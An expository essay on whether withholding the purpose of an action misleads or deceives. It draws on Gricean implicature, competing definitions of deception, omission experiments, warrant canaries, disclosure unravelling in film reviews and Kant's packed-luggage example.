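# Whether withholding the purpose of an action can avoid misleading or deceiving

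## Lying, misleading and keeping silent

Someone withholds the purpose of an action when they do something that other people can see, or will hear about, but decline to say what it is for. Individuals do this, as do governments that launch satellites and companies that buy up land. The practice is close to lying and deception, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Some hold that silence can deceive much as a false statement can, while others hold that it usually only leaves people uninformed.

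A simple case illustrates the disagreement. A man starts digging a large hole in his back garden, in full view of the street. He is building a bomb shelter and thinks people would laugh at him if they knew. The woman next door asks him what the hole is for.

If he answered, "A swimming pool," he would be lying. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, and most definitions add a further condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional condition is that the speaker intends the other person to believe the statement. The philosopher Thomas Carson instead requires that the speaker make the statement in a setting where he vouches for its truth. The man's answer would be a lie under either definition, even if the woman knew that he hated water and didn't believe him.

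He might say instead, "My daughter learned to swim this summer." This is true, but the woman will draw the wrong conclusion from it. To mislead is to lead someone towards a false belief without asserting anything false. People do it by accident or on purpose. If he says he wants somewhere cool to keep his wine, and he does intend to keep wine down there, he tells a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

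He could also deceive her without words, by leaving a pool catalogue on the garden wall for her to notice. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, or to go on holding one, by words, by conduct or, though this is disputed, by silence. Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so if the woman isn't fooled by the catalogue, he has only tried to deceive her.

Or he might say, "I'd rather not tell you." Then he is withholding, which means not giving information that one has, whether or not this misleads anyone. The woman may go indoors with no idea what the hole is for, which is different from having a false idea. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who cannot name the capital of Estonia is not in the same state as someone who thinks it is Riga. If she never asks and he never mentions it, the digging is a non-announcement, an action in plain sight with no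 statement of its purpose.

### What a silence conveys

Silence can itself convey a message, which complicates this scheme. The standard account of how people convey more than they say comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). According to his cooperative principle, people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. He grouped under it maxims about truth, relevance, clarity and quantity. Under the maxims of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, but no more.

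Hearers use these expectations to work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan assumes that her reply bears on his question and knows that she can't both work and go to the party, so he concludes that she means no, although she hasn't said it. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. A very common kind comes from Quantity, as when "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, because a speaker who thought that all did would be expected to say so. The speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "indeed, all do", which leaves room to deny it later.

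Barb conveyed her refusal by saying something else, and Grice's definition requires this. *Omissive Implicature* (Swanson, 2016) argues that leaving something unsaid can work similarly. Let S be a sentence the speaker could have said, such as "It's a bomb shelter."

1. The people present expect the speaker to say S, or something like it, and the expectation is plain to everyone. Swanson thinks that Grice's readers have dwelt too much on the pressure to be brief and too little on the pressure to contribute.
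2. The speaker manifestly does not say S.
3. The hearer treats the omission as the act of a rational person and looks for its explanation. The least that she can conclude is that the speaker did not have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say S. This is what Swanson calls an omissive implicature.
4. She then asks why he lacked sufficient reason. She may get no further, or she may conclude that he meant something stronger, most often that S is false.

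Context determines whether she can take the fourth step, and in which direction. A well-informed speaker who says "Prayer is permitted here" normally conveys that prayer is not required, whereas a nurse who tells a patient "You can come in now" normally conveys that the patient has to come in. Both speakers leave a stronger sentence unsaid, but courtesy gives the nurse a reason to avoid "You have to", so the patient does not infer that the stronger sentence is false. Swanson states no general rule for sorting such cases and doubts that there is one.

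When a purpose is withheld, the important words in his formula are "all things considered". The man may lack sufficient reason to say "It's a bomb shelter" because it is not a bomb shelter. But it may also be one, and he may lack sufficient reason to say so because he is embarrassed, has promised his wife not to talk about it, or regards his garden as his own business. The omissive implicature is true in all these cases, so it hardly helps the woman tell them apart. His silence about a shelter is much evidence against there being one only when the other explanations are implausible.

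Swanson's examples support this. A spokesman for the U.S. Steel Corporation, asked in an interview whether a certain site held the graves of convict labourers, answered "Possibly, quite possibly" and said that he was unable to say that it did. Swanson observes that the spokesman's duty to his employer fully explains why he would not assert it, so nobody has to suppose that he doubted it. Similarly, a person who keeps quiet under threat conveys that they lacked sufficient reason to speak, but nothing about whether they consent. It seems right to treat secrecy the same way. When everyone can see that a person has a standing reason to keep quiet, whatever the truth may be, their silence is almost no evidence of what the truth is. The woman can still rule out the purposes that he would happily have announced, but she doesn't need a message from him to do that.

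An unexplained silence may still convey something about the speaker. Grice held that when several explanations would fit, the speaker conveys only that one or another of them is true. Swanson finds this incomplete. Nazi leaders never apologised for their followers' violence or said why they did not, and Swanson reads this as a display of power, which showed that they were above both apologising and explaining themselves. A man who says "I'd rather not tell you" over a garden fence does the same to a much smaller degree. He implies that he does not think he owes the woman an explanation, which she may resent, but she is no more deceived about the hole.

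Several people's silences can also together create a false belief that nobody intended. Swanson imagines diners at a table who would each like some hot sauce but do not want to send the waiter on a special trip. The waiter asks if they need anything else, nobody speaks, and after a while everyone takes it as settled that nobody wants any.

### Silence in an exchange and silence on a topic

Klieber, in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, separates literal silence, where a person says nothing, from silence by omission, where a person speaks but leaves out a particular matter. She thinks the two need different treatment because only the second gives us words to interpret.

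Klieber's own subject is literal silence. Suppose the woman says, "It's a pool, isn't it?" and the man goes on digging without answering. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that speakers are entitled by default to assume that someone who stays silent after an assertion has not rejected it, and that people who stay silent should be aware of this. On his view, the woman may assume she has guessed right. Klieber objects that silence often signals rejection. In one of her cases, a man tells his partner that they will get through their troubles because they love each other. She looks at him and says nothing, and he understands that she doesn't agree. Klieber therefore prefers to settle the meaning of a silence case by case.

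The two accounts are more similar than they look when someone has a secret. Goldberg allows that several circumstances can defeat the entitlement, including serious consequences for the silent person if they speak up. If the woman knows that the man never discusses his plans, neither account gives her good grounds to take his silence as a yes. But if she has no idea that he has anything to hide, she probably will take it as a yes, and he should expect that.

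The man can instead keep silent by omission. He chats freely about the depth of the hole, the clay, the price of hiring a digger and the date the lorries will leave, but never mentions what the work is for. The more he volunteers, the more natural it is to suppose that he has left out nothing of interest. Swanson describes a prolonged form of this, in which no single omission is surprising but the whole series is. His example is the philosophers who wrote book after book on rights and personhood but never one on the conquest of the Indies or the enslavement of Africans. Readers could infer from the body of work that these subjects mattered less.

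How much people may expect to be told also depends on who is asking. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon distinguishes reticence from keeping a secret. An aeroplane passenger who doesn't mention her salary or her inoperable tumour while chatting with a stranger is being reticent. These facts are irrelevant to the conversation and the conventions for leaving them out are common knowledge, so the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon quotes, denies that such reserve is dishonest. If she doesn't tell her own son about the tumour, she may well be keeping a secret. By this distinction, the man is reticent while he and the woman discuss the weather, but he is keeping a secret once she asks about the hole.

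Mahon counts neither as deception, because in neither case does the man aim to cause a false belief. If he keeps quiet so that the woman will believe something false, he is attempting to deceive her, not merely being reticent. Mahon argues that even a secret may need a justification, though a weaker one than a lie needs. Most moral philosophers say that a lie needs a justification and a secret generally does not.

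### When silence deceives

Now suppose the neighbours start a rumour that the hole is for a pool, and the woman believes it. The man, who has said nothing to anyone, hears of this and is relieved. Has he deceived her?

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave the most inclusive answer, in a 1977 paper on the intent to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, they held that a person can deceive by omission as well as by commission. In each case the deception is positive if the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and negative if the victim loses a true belief or never acquires it. An adult who does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus, for example, deceives by omission. On this account the man deceives the woman when he lets the rumour stand. But he would also deceive her, even without intending to, if there were no rumour and he answered her question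 with "I'd rather not tell you", since that leaves her without a true belief.

If deception is defined that broadly, every withheld purpose is a deception, and the word no longer distinguishes the man who declines to answer from the man who says "A swimming pool." The encyclopedia's objection is that someone who has acquired no false belief is uninformed but has not been deceived. That seems right against the negative half of the scheme. It doesn't affect the positive half, because the woman who believes in the pool is mistaken and the man could easily correct her.

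Carson defines deception more narrowly in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and he treats withholding information as a separate thing. An earlier definition of his also counts causing someone to persist in a false belief. Whether the man deceives the woman by leaving the rumour alone then depends on what his silence causes and what he intends by it. If she would have gone on believing in the pool whatever he did, his silence doesn't cause her to persist. If she comes to him in doubt and he says nothing so that the doubt will pass, he arguably does cause it. Mahon has put forward a still stricter definition, which requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. A catalogue on the wall is evidence of a pool, but a man who says nothing when nobody has asked him supplies no evidence, even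 if the rumour suits him.

Withholding also differs from concealing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's 2010 book, lists the two, along with keeping someone in the dark, as separate concepts that Carson defines. In the garden, the man withholds when he declines to answer, and he conceals when he stretches a tarpaulin over the hole and has the steel doors delivered at night. Mahon classes concealment as a form of deception. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey takes a partly similar view, arguing that a person can be deceptive without intending anyone to believe the false thing he says. Her examples are statements, such as the testimony of a frightened witness whom nobody will believe, but if she is right about them, the lack of an intended false belief would not by itself clear the man with the tarpaulin of deception.

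Plain silence does sometimes deceive. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, grants this but sees a "large and principled break" between lying or misleading and merely not revealing what one knows. Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, holds that people can deceive by not saying things, and that not speaking may even be lying when others can construe it as a communication. The clearest instance is an agreed signal. If the man has promised to knock on the woman's door unless the hole is a pool, he tells her that it is a pool by not knocking. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept silent and did not raise his hand in answer to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury.

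Dynel (2020), in *To Say the Least*, explains deceptive withholding as a breach of Grice's first maxim of Quantity that creates a covertly untruthful meaning. The speaker says less than the exchange requires, and the hearer, assuming the answer is complete, infers something false. If the woman asks what the hole is for and the man replies, "Oh, the drainage at the back is terrible," he withholds deceptively even if every word is true. "I'd rather not tell you" also gives her less than she asked for, but does so openly, so she has no reason to think the answer complete. Dynel classes some cases with words of degree as outright lies, and "I've done some of the digging", said by a man who has finished it, may be one.

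The psychologist Paul Ekman is at the far end of the range of views. The Paul Ekman Group's *Deception* defines a lie as a deliberate choice to mislead someone without giving notice of the intention, and makes concealment one of its two primary types. On this view, an employee who has lost his job that day and shrugs off his partner's question about work is lying. The drawback is that this definition makes lying and intentional deception the same thing. The clause about notice is still useful, because someone who openly refuses to answer does give a kind of notice that they are withholding something.

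### How people use the word "lie"

Philosophers in these disputes often appeal to what people would ordinarily say. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, tested part of this in five pre-registered experiments with adults in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 105 people read about Mary and Bob, who own a paint shop together. Mary asks Bob to tell her when the lime-green paint runs low so they can order more, but Bob doesn't want any more. In one version he sees that the paint is running low and doesn't tell her. In the other he tells her that they have plenty. Asked to answer yes or no to whether Bob had lied, 92% said yes when he made the false statement and 58% said yes when he kept silent. The 58% was not significantly different from chance.

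The researchers suspected that some participants had treated Bob's silence as a signal. Some silences are designed to be signals. A company with a "warrant canary", for example, states every day that it has received no secret government order for its customers' data, and if the statement fails to appear, attentive readers know that an order has come. In the second experiment, again with 105 people, the researchers therefore had Bob keep silent in both versions, after first either agreeing or refusing to be responsible for telling Mary. When he had agreed, 85% called the silence a lie, compared with 41% when he had refused. The researchers could not tell whether the agreement had turned the later silence into a statement that there was enough paint, or whether participants thought that Bob had lied when he agreed.

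The third experiment used the first story again and changed only the form of the question. Another 105 people could tick any of four descriptions of Bob: that he withheld information, told Mary that they had enough, lied to her, or misled her. When Bob stayed silent, 96% ticked "withheld", 25% "misled" and 6% "lied". When he spoke falsely, 83% ticked "lied". The fourth experiment, with 210 people, compared a low-stakes story about low stock with a high-stakes one about paint that had tested positive for toxins. When the stakes were low, 14% called the silence a lie and 91% called the false statement one. When the stakes were high, the figures were 25% and 96%, but the difference for silence was not significant. In the fifth experiment, which divided 616 people among six different stories, 15% called silence a lie and 87% called false statements lies. Chernak and colleagues conclude that when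 people call an omission a lie, they probably do so "for lack of a better word", though they concede that their stories may have lacked some crucial ingredient.

This is good evidence about the English word "lie", and it counts against Ekman's definition as an account of ordinary usage. It is weaker evidence about deception. Participants could not tick "deceived", and they were not told what Mary came to believe, so they had to guess whether the silence had misled her. The drop from 58% to 6% also shows that the results depend heavily on which answers are offered, since people who could tick "withheld information" may have felt that this described Bob's silence well enough. And no survey of word use can show whether Bob did wrong, or whether he owed Mary the information. The effect of his earlier promise is the finding that applies best to other cases, since it suggests that people judge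 a silence partly by what came before it.

### Five questions

Classifying a withheld purpose therefore requires knowing much more than that somebody kept quiet. The same questions arise whether a neighbour, a government or a company is digging.

- Who is the audience? The woman next door, the planning office and a passing burglar all see the same hole, and the man may keep silent towards one of them on account of another.
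- What may that audience expect to hear? A stranger may expect very little. A planning officer may have a legal right to an answer, in which case the man has a duty to disclose, that is, an obligation to give the information without being asked. Such a duty can also come from a role or a promise.
- What will the audience infer from the silence? This depends on whether people know that he has a reason to be silent, and on which purposes seem likely to them already.
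- What has he said before? A promise to tell, a remark about drainage or a long habit of explaining everything he builds can each turn a later silence into something close to a statement.
- Does he intend a false belief? He may want the woman to think that it is a pool, he may merely foresee that she will, or he may not care what she thinks so long as she does not find out about the shelter.

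## How people infer a purpose from silence

The woman next door can infer something about the purpose of the hole without being told. In her experience, people putting in a pool talk about it for months, and people replacing a drain complain about the cost. The man has done neither, so she now thinks a pool or a drain is less likely, and a purpose that people prefer to keep quiet about is more likely. This is elimination, which means inferring a purpose by ruling out those that the person would have announced.

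In elimination, the woman treats the man's silence as evidence, just as she might treat mud on his boots as evidence of a walk. Unlike an omissive implicature, this inference doesn't require a conversation or a shared expectation that he will speak. He doesn't have to mean anything by his silence or know that anyone is watching, and a burglar passing in the street can reason the same way. The man also can't cancel the inference. If he tells her to read nothing into his silence, he makes clear that he isn't hinting, but her reasoning is still as good as before because pool owners are still as talkative.

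Bayes's theorem gives the strength of the evidence:

P(purpose i | silence) = P(i)q(i) / Σⱼ P(j)q(j)

Here P(i) is the probability she gave purpose i before considering the silence, and q(i) is the chance that someone with that purpose would not announce it. The sum runs over every purpose she thinks possible.

Suppose that of every 100 large holes in a town, 25 have a purpose that the digger always keeps secret. If the other 75 diggers all explain their holes, an unexplained hole must be one of the 25. If 20% of those 75 say nothing, another 15 holes go unexplained, and the chance that an unexplained hole is one of the 25 falls to 62.5% (25 in 40). If nobody ever explains a hole, the chance stays at 25%, and an observer learns nothing from the silence.

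The result depends on the ratio between the values of q. In the middle case, people with a secret purpose are five times as likely to keep quiet as the rest, so silence multiplies the odds of a secret purpose by five, from 1:3 to 5:3. Silence therefore can't help her choose between two purposes that people are equally likely to hide. If nobody ever announces a bomb shelter or a cache of stolen silver, the man's silence makes both more likely but doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities.

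Someone with a sensitive purpose can weaken the inference by keeping quiet about harmless actions too. The American military adopted this policy, known as uniform silence, for its satellites in the 1960s. The inference gets weaker as more harmless actions go unexplained. If half of the harmless diggers keep quiet, the chance that a silent digger has a secret purpose is 40%, and if nine in ten do, it is 27%. The chance never falls below the original 25%, so even complete silence leaves people as suspicious as they were to begin with. Uniform silence also gives up whatever benefits would have come from explaining the harmless actions. And each time somebody announces a harmless purpose, the remaining silences become more suspicious.

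### A practice that people rely on

Silence can also give people good reason to be less suspicious. Suppose a refinery sometimes burns off gas from a tall stack in view of the town, and one flare in ten is a response to a dangerous fault. The manager telephones the town hall about 95% of the dangerous flares and none of the routine ones. Out of 1,000 flares, 100 are dangerous, and he leaves five of those unannounced along with all 900 routine ones. When residents see a flare and hear nothing, the chance that it is dangerous is 5 in 905, or about 0.55%, so they are right not to be alarmed.

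Now suppose that the manager stops calling without telling anyone. The chance that an unannounced flare is dangerous is now 10%, but the residents still believe that it is 0.55%. Their reasoning is sound, but their figure for q is out of date, and only the manager knows it. Even if they think there is a one in ten chance that he has dropped the practice, their estimate rises only to about 1.6%.

The manager has said nothing false, but he established the practice of calling and people rely on it, so each flare without a call reassures them just as a false all-clear would. If he stopped calling so that they would keep feeling safe, he is deceiving them on any account that allows silence to deceive. If he merely forgot, he has misled them.

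Secrecy orders impose a version of this problem on American internet companies. Many of these companies publish counts of the requests for user data they receive from the authorities, so users expect to hear of such requests. But national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, generally come with a secrecy order. For the requests that may worry users most, q is therefore close to 1, and a user who trusts the company's usual openness will be wrongly reassured by its silence.

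A company can get round this with a warrant canary, a statement that it publishes only while it has received no secret order. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* describes the canary that the discussion site Reddit published in January 2015, in a report that listed 55 requests for user data. Reddit stated that it had never received a classified demand for user information, whether by national security letter or by foreign-intelligence surveillance order, and that it would try to tell the public if it did. The next report, at the end of March 2016, omitted the statement. Fortune (2016) explained that a missing canary implies that the company has received a national security letter. Just Security wrote more cautiously that Reddit had "(probably)" received a request.

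Readers had more to go on than elimination, because Reddit had told them in advance that it would try to let them know. The missing paragraph therefore came close to being a statement, like the knock that the man and the woman next door agreed on. How much readers could learn from it still depended on q, since a company may also drop its canary because a lawyer gets nervous or someone is editing the page. In August 2018, *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* (Schneier, 2018), a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, passed on a report that the file-storage company's canary had disappeared. A commenter replied that it had been missing only for a few minutes during a routine update. A blog comment is weak evidence about what happened at SpiderOak, but readers who assume that canaries never lapse for innocent reasons could easily make the error it describes and mistake maintenance for a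 secret warrant.

Readers also can't tell from a missing canary which kind of order a company has received. Under the government's rules, a company that has received one type of national security request may not announce that it has not received another, so a single letter would have been enough to make Reddit remove its whole statement. Just Security quotes Schneier's complaint that readers did not know whether the request concerned one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it. It is also legally unsettled whether the government could compel a company to keep publishing a canary after it had become false. If it could, users would have little reason to trust a canary that was still in place.

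### Why silence might give everything away

When people choose whether to speak, they often consider what others will conclude if they don't. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that, under certain conditions, this makes it impossible to hide anything by keeping quiet.

*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates the argument with film studios, which usually show a film to critics before its release but sometimes don't. Suppose that film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each studio knows its own film's quality. Suppose also that reviews report quality accurately and that a studio earns more the better people expect its film to be.

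1. Studios start by withholding every film below 50. People who know this expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of 25, the average of the withheld films.
2. A studio with a film of 40 now does better by inviting the critics, since 40 is better than the 25 that people would otherwise assume. The same is true of every film above 25.
3. Only films of 25 or less are still unreviewed, so people expect 12.5 from them, and studios whose films are better than that invite the critics too.
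4. The reasoning applies at any cutoff. If studios withhold all films below x, people expect x/2, and every film between x/2 and x gains from reviews. The process ends only when the very worst films are left.

Economists call this unravelling. Once it is complete, everyone knows exactly what a missing review means, so a studio hides nothing by withholding its film.

Unravelling can stop if the audience doubts whether the silent party knows anything. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to a 1985 paper by Dye, in which the audience cannot tell whether a silent party is withholding information or has none. Suppose only studios could report the quality of their films, and half of them did not know it. The films without a report would include those of the ignorant studios, with an average quality of 50, and the bad ones that other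 studios were hiding. Unravelling would stop at about 41. Studios that knew their films were worse than that would keep quiet, people would expect a quality of 41 from any film without a report, and no studio would gain by acting differently. If only a tenth of the studios were ignorant, the cutoff would drop to about 24.

The cost of disclosure can also stop it, as Jovanovic and Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. If inviting critics cost a studio the equivalent of 10 points of quality, only films better than 20 would be worth reviewing. People would expect 10 from the rest, so a studio with a film of exactly 20 would end up with 10 whether or not it invited them. The cost matters only when it outweighs the gain from disclosure, a condition *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) works out formally. If the cost were 1 point, studios would keep only films below 2 from the critics.

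When the secret is a purpose, the main obstacle to disclosing it is probably the harm that disclosure can do. A government that tells its citizens what a satellite photographs also tells the country being photographed, so it may prefer to put up with its citizens' suspicions. Purposes are also harder to check than films. A critic can watch the film, but a man who tells his neighbours that he is digging a pool can offer only his word and perhaps some drawings. Unravelling requires information that others can verify. Without it, honest people gain less from explaining themselves, since anyone with something to hide can give the same explanation.

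Unravelling also shows why it is hard to keep everyone silent. A studio with a decent film speaks up because it keeps the profit from doing so. A hundred separate diggers, most of whom are only building pools, would face the same temptation. But a government that controls both its harmless launches and its secret ones can order silence about all of them and bear the loss itself.

### How people actually read silence

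Films are a good test of the theory because neither obstacle applies well to them. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* points out that showing a film to critics costs thousands of dollars, against a median production budget of $35 million. Studios also show nearly all their films to test audiences, so they have a fair idea of the quality. The theory therefore predicts that studios will withhold almost no films from critics, and that people will assume an unreviewed film is terrible.

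Brown and colleagues (2012, 2013) studied films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios released 163 of the 1,414 films without showing them to critics first. When reviews of these films did appear, usually by the Monday after release, the average critics' score was 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. After adjustment for critics' scores, budget, advertising, the number of cinemas and other factors, these films earned more than films reviewed before release. They would have earned about the same if people had inferred their low quality from the lack of early reviews. The difference was 10 to 30% in the published version of *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), based on 1,303 films, and 20 to 30% in the 2013 paper.

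Viewers also seem to have been disappointed. On the Internet Movie Database, they rated unreviewed films about half a point lower, out of ten, than reviewed films of comparable quality. The extra revenue was smaller in foreign markets, where films often opened after the American reviews had come out. Brown and colleagues explain these results by supposing that many people take only a step or two of the unravelling argument. Someone who takes no steps thinks that an unreviewed film is average, a 50. Someone who takes one step realises that studios hide their below-average films and expects a 25. A model that mixes such people fitted the data better than one in which everyone follows the argument to the end.

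Brown and colleagues warn that they have not shown that withholding reviews caused the higher revenue, because studios chose which films to withhold and never withheld a very good one. For example, an awful film with a brilliant trailer might earn more than its quality deserves and also be one that a studio would want to withhold. They tested this explanation indirectly and found that heavy marketing went with lower revenue for unreviewed films, which counts against it. The effect was small and could have been chance for films released from 2000 to 2005, but it was large for those released from 2006 to 2009. The share of films that studios withheld also rose between the two periods, from about 6% to 18%. Perhaps studios noticed that they could withhold reviews without losing audiences, and audiences were slower to realize what withholding meant.

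A more important difficulty for the study of silence is that many moviegoers probably didn't know whether critics had seen the film. They may have failed to notice that reviews were missing, rather than reasoned badly from their absence, and people can't use a silence they haven't noticed to rule out purposes.

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems because the experimenter controls what each player knows. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one person, the sender, decided whether to reveal a piece of private information to another, the receiver. The experimenters randomly re-paired the players after each round. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers assumed the withheld news was better than it was, unless they had repeated feedback on the results of earlier rounds. The senders seem to have known this, since their expectations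 of what receivers would do were accurate on average. Senders who withheld more also had different expectations from those who withheld less.

According to *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers make this error because they partly ignore the link between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to reveal. In terms of the formula, they treat q as nearly the same for good and bad news, so silence hardly changes their estimate.

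Similar evidence exists outside the laboratory. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) reviews several field studies, including Frondel, Gerster and Vance's study of house sales. Owners lowered their asking prices only when the law required them to disclose their houses' energy efficiency, and those who had previously not disclosed it lowered them most. If buyers had already assumed the worst about houses whose owners stayed silent, disclosure should have made much less difference.

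In their own experiment, Benndorf and colleagues studied the people who keep silent. Players were "workers" with different levels of productivity, and each decided whether to pay a fee to reveal theirs. Those who revealed it earned their productivity minus the fee, and those who concealed it each earned the average productivity of the concealers. This formula replaced an employer, so the workers in effect faced an audience that reasoned perfectly. Even so, in an earlier experiment of this kind in 2015, only slightly more than half of the players revealed their productivity, while the theory predicted 83.3%.

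The researchers suspected that the players were not thinking far enough ahead. A moderately productive worker gains from revealing her productivity only if the more productive workers reveal theirs, and she has to foresee that they will. The new experiment therefore gave players five minutes to decide. Some could see the others' current choices on a screen and change their own as often as they liked, while others chose without seeing anyone else's. The fee was high for some groups and low for others. With visible choices and a low fee, 95% revealed their productivity, which is almost complete unravelling. Making choices visible and lowering the fee each increased disclosure, though one of these effects was only weakly significant.

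People with fairly good news often stay silent because they haven't worked out that they would do better to speak. An audience that follows the advice to assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet will therefore be unfair to many of them, and its estimates will be too pessimistic. How suspicious an audience should be depends on who actually keeps quiet, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

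What people infer from silence also depends on what else they have heard. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's private information, and varied the strength of the correlation. The more favourable the signal was, the less senders disclosed and the better receivers thought of what senders withheld. The signal could even leave receivers knowing less than they would have known without it. This loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, because the signal was then reliable enough to influence receivers but not reliable enough to replace disclosure. A good reputation probably works similarly. A well-liked company can keep quiet with little harm to itself, because people judge what it withholds by what they already think of it.

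### Misreading and deception

The experiments suggest that many people do not work out what a silence means, and that those who keep silent often know this. This often undermines a defence that people who withhold information sometimes give, that they deceived nobody because anyone could have worked out what the silence meant. The defence would be good if everyone always did work it out.

But a person who fails to draw a conclusion from silence is usually left uninformed rather than deceived. Suppose 20% of harmless diggers keep quiet, so the woman next door should put the chance of a secret purpose at 62.5%. If she infers nothing from the man's silence, she stays at 25%, her estimate before he started digging. She has overlooked evidence, but his silence has not given her a false belief. The residents near the refinery are much worse off, because silence can make people confidently wrong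 when someone has secretly abandoned a practice they rely on. The manager's silence lowers their estimate from 10% to 0.55%, and it most misleads those who have paid the closest attention to his habits.

Films are a harder case. Someone who expects an average film and gets one rated 30 was mistaken, and the studio made money from the mistake. *To Review or Not to Review?* reports that one studio executive, Greg Basser, said all critics can do for a bad film is put someone off going. He was admitting that he wants to keep people from learning something. He wasn't quite admitting that he wants them to believe something false, although a studio that withholds a bad film from critics does need some people to think it better than it is. Jin and colleagues' senders are closer to deceiving, because they could predict the receivers' mistakes and appear to have acted on their predictions. Carson's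 broader definition of deception includes causing someone to persist in a false belief, so under it a sender who withholds bad news to preserve a mistake may be deceiving the receiver. Under Mahon's stricter definition, which requires the deceiver to supply the evidence for the false belief, the sender is only withholding.

Whether anyone was fooled therefore depends on the audience. Feedback helped the receivers in the laboratory, but someone who sees a single unexplained hole or launch may never learn its purpose. A foreign intelligence service that has tracked a hundred launches has had plenty of feedback, so it may learn a good deal from a silence that leaves newspaper readers no better informed.

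## Kant's packed luggage: an act meant to be misread

The film studios and the silent senders took advantage of mistakes their audiences were already inclined to make. A person can also create the mistake by doing something in plain sight and saying nothing about it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) discussed such a case with his students and was surprisingly lenient about it.

Kant was otherwise very strict about lying. In a 1797 essay, he argued that a man must answer truthfully even when a murderer at his door asks where his friend is hiding. Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that, on this view, asserting what one does not believe is wrong whatever the consequences. But Mahon (2011) observes in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* that scholars have written far more about why Kant forbade lying than about what he counted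 as a lie.

In *Lectures on Ethics* (1930), Louis Infield's translation of notes from lectures Kant gave in the late 1770s, Kant describes a man who packs his luggage so that people will think he is going on a journey, which they do. Kant holds that the man has not lied to them, because he had not undertaken to express his mind and they had no right to demand a declaration from him. He adds the case of John Law, the financier behind the Mississippi Company, who kept building so that nobody would guess he was about to flee. The notes may not preserve Kant's exact words. Several sets survive, including the Collins notes that philosophers often cite, but they are so alike that they probably descend from one original, so their agreement doesn't confirm his phrasing.

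### The argument step by step

Kant's defence of the man with the luggage runs roughly as follows.

1. A person lies only if he has given others to understand that he is telling them what he thinks.
2. The man gives nobody to understand this by packing.
3. The onlookers have no right to demand that he tell them his plans.
4. He has therefore not lied to them.

Kant introduces the example by remarking that one can deceive without making any statement, and he does not claim that the man is innocent of deception.

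The first step seems to require every liar to begin by promising to speak his mind. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, calls this unrealistic and points out that Kant's later works no longer insist on it in the same terms. By 1797 Kant defined a lie as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person. Proops and Sorensen, in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies*, argue that for most of his career Kant also required an intention to deceive, and that he later dropped this requirement. On their reading, this is why he told his students that a man with a thief's hand at his throat does not lie if he gives a false answer about where his money is. The thief expects a false answer, so it can't deceive him. The murderer at the door has just as much reason to expect a false answer, yet the later Kant calls that answer a lie. Neither change makes much difference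 to the man with the luggage. He intends to deceive, so at every stage of Kant's thinking he avoids lying only because he has made no declaration.

Whether that is true depends on what a declaration is. Bacin argues, against Mahon (2009) in *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, that nothing in Kant's remarks rules out a declaration without words. A nod in answer to "Are you leaving?" would be one, and so would an agreed signal, like the knock on the neighbour's door. But people don't ordinarily pack to tell anyone anything, and the trick works because the onlookers assume the man would be packing whether or not they were there. If they suspected he was doing it for their benefit, they would wonder why he wanted them to think he was leaving. A liar asks people to take his word, whereas this man needs them not to notice that he is addressing them at all. The second step therefore holds, but this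 does him little credit, because he has planted evidence instead of making a declaration.

The third step is true of strangers in the street. It is much more doubtful for people with money in Law's company, who had an obvious interest in knowing whether he was about to flee. Even someone with no right to be told something may have a right not to be tricked about it. A woman can refuse to tell her neighbour what she earns, but that doesn't mean she may leave a forged payslip where he will find it.

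Kant thought that a lie could be wrong even if the listener had no right to the truth. In the same lecture, he imagines promising a swindler the truth and then not telling it. The swindler can't complain, because he had no right to the truth, but Kant says that he himself would still be a liar, because he would have violated the rights of humanity in general. In 1797 he defended a similar position against the French writer Benjamin Constant, who held that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it. Kant replied, as MacIntyre (1994) recounts in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, that truthfulness in statements one cannot avoid making is a duty to everybody. The onlookers' lack of a right to know therefore explains why the man may keep his plans to himself, but not why he may stage a departure.

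It does follow that the man who packs has not lied, but he may still have done something else wrong. According to notes from Kant's lectures in the early 1790s, which Bacin quotes, Kant said that in ethics "every knowing deception" is impermissible, even without any injury. The passage is about false declarations, so Kant may not have meant it to cover packing luggage. If he meant it as broadly as it reads, it also prohibits what the man did.

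### Three people with luggage

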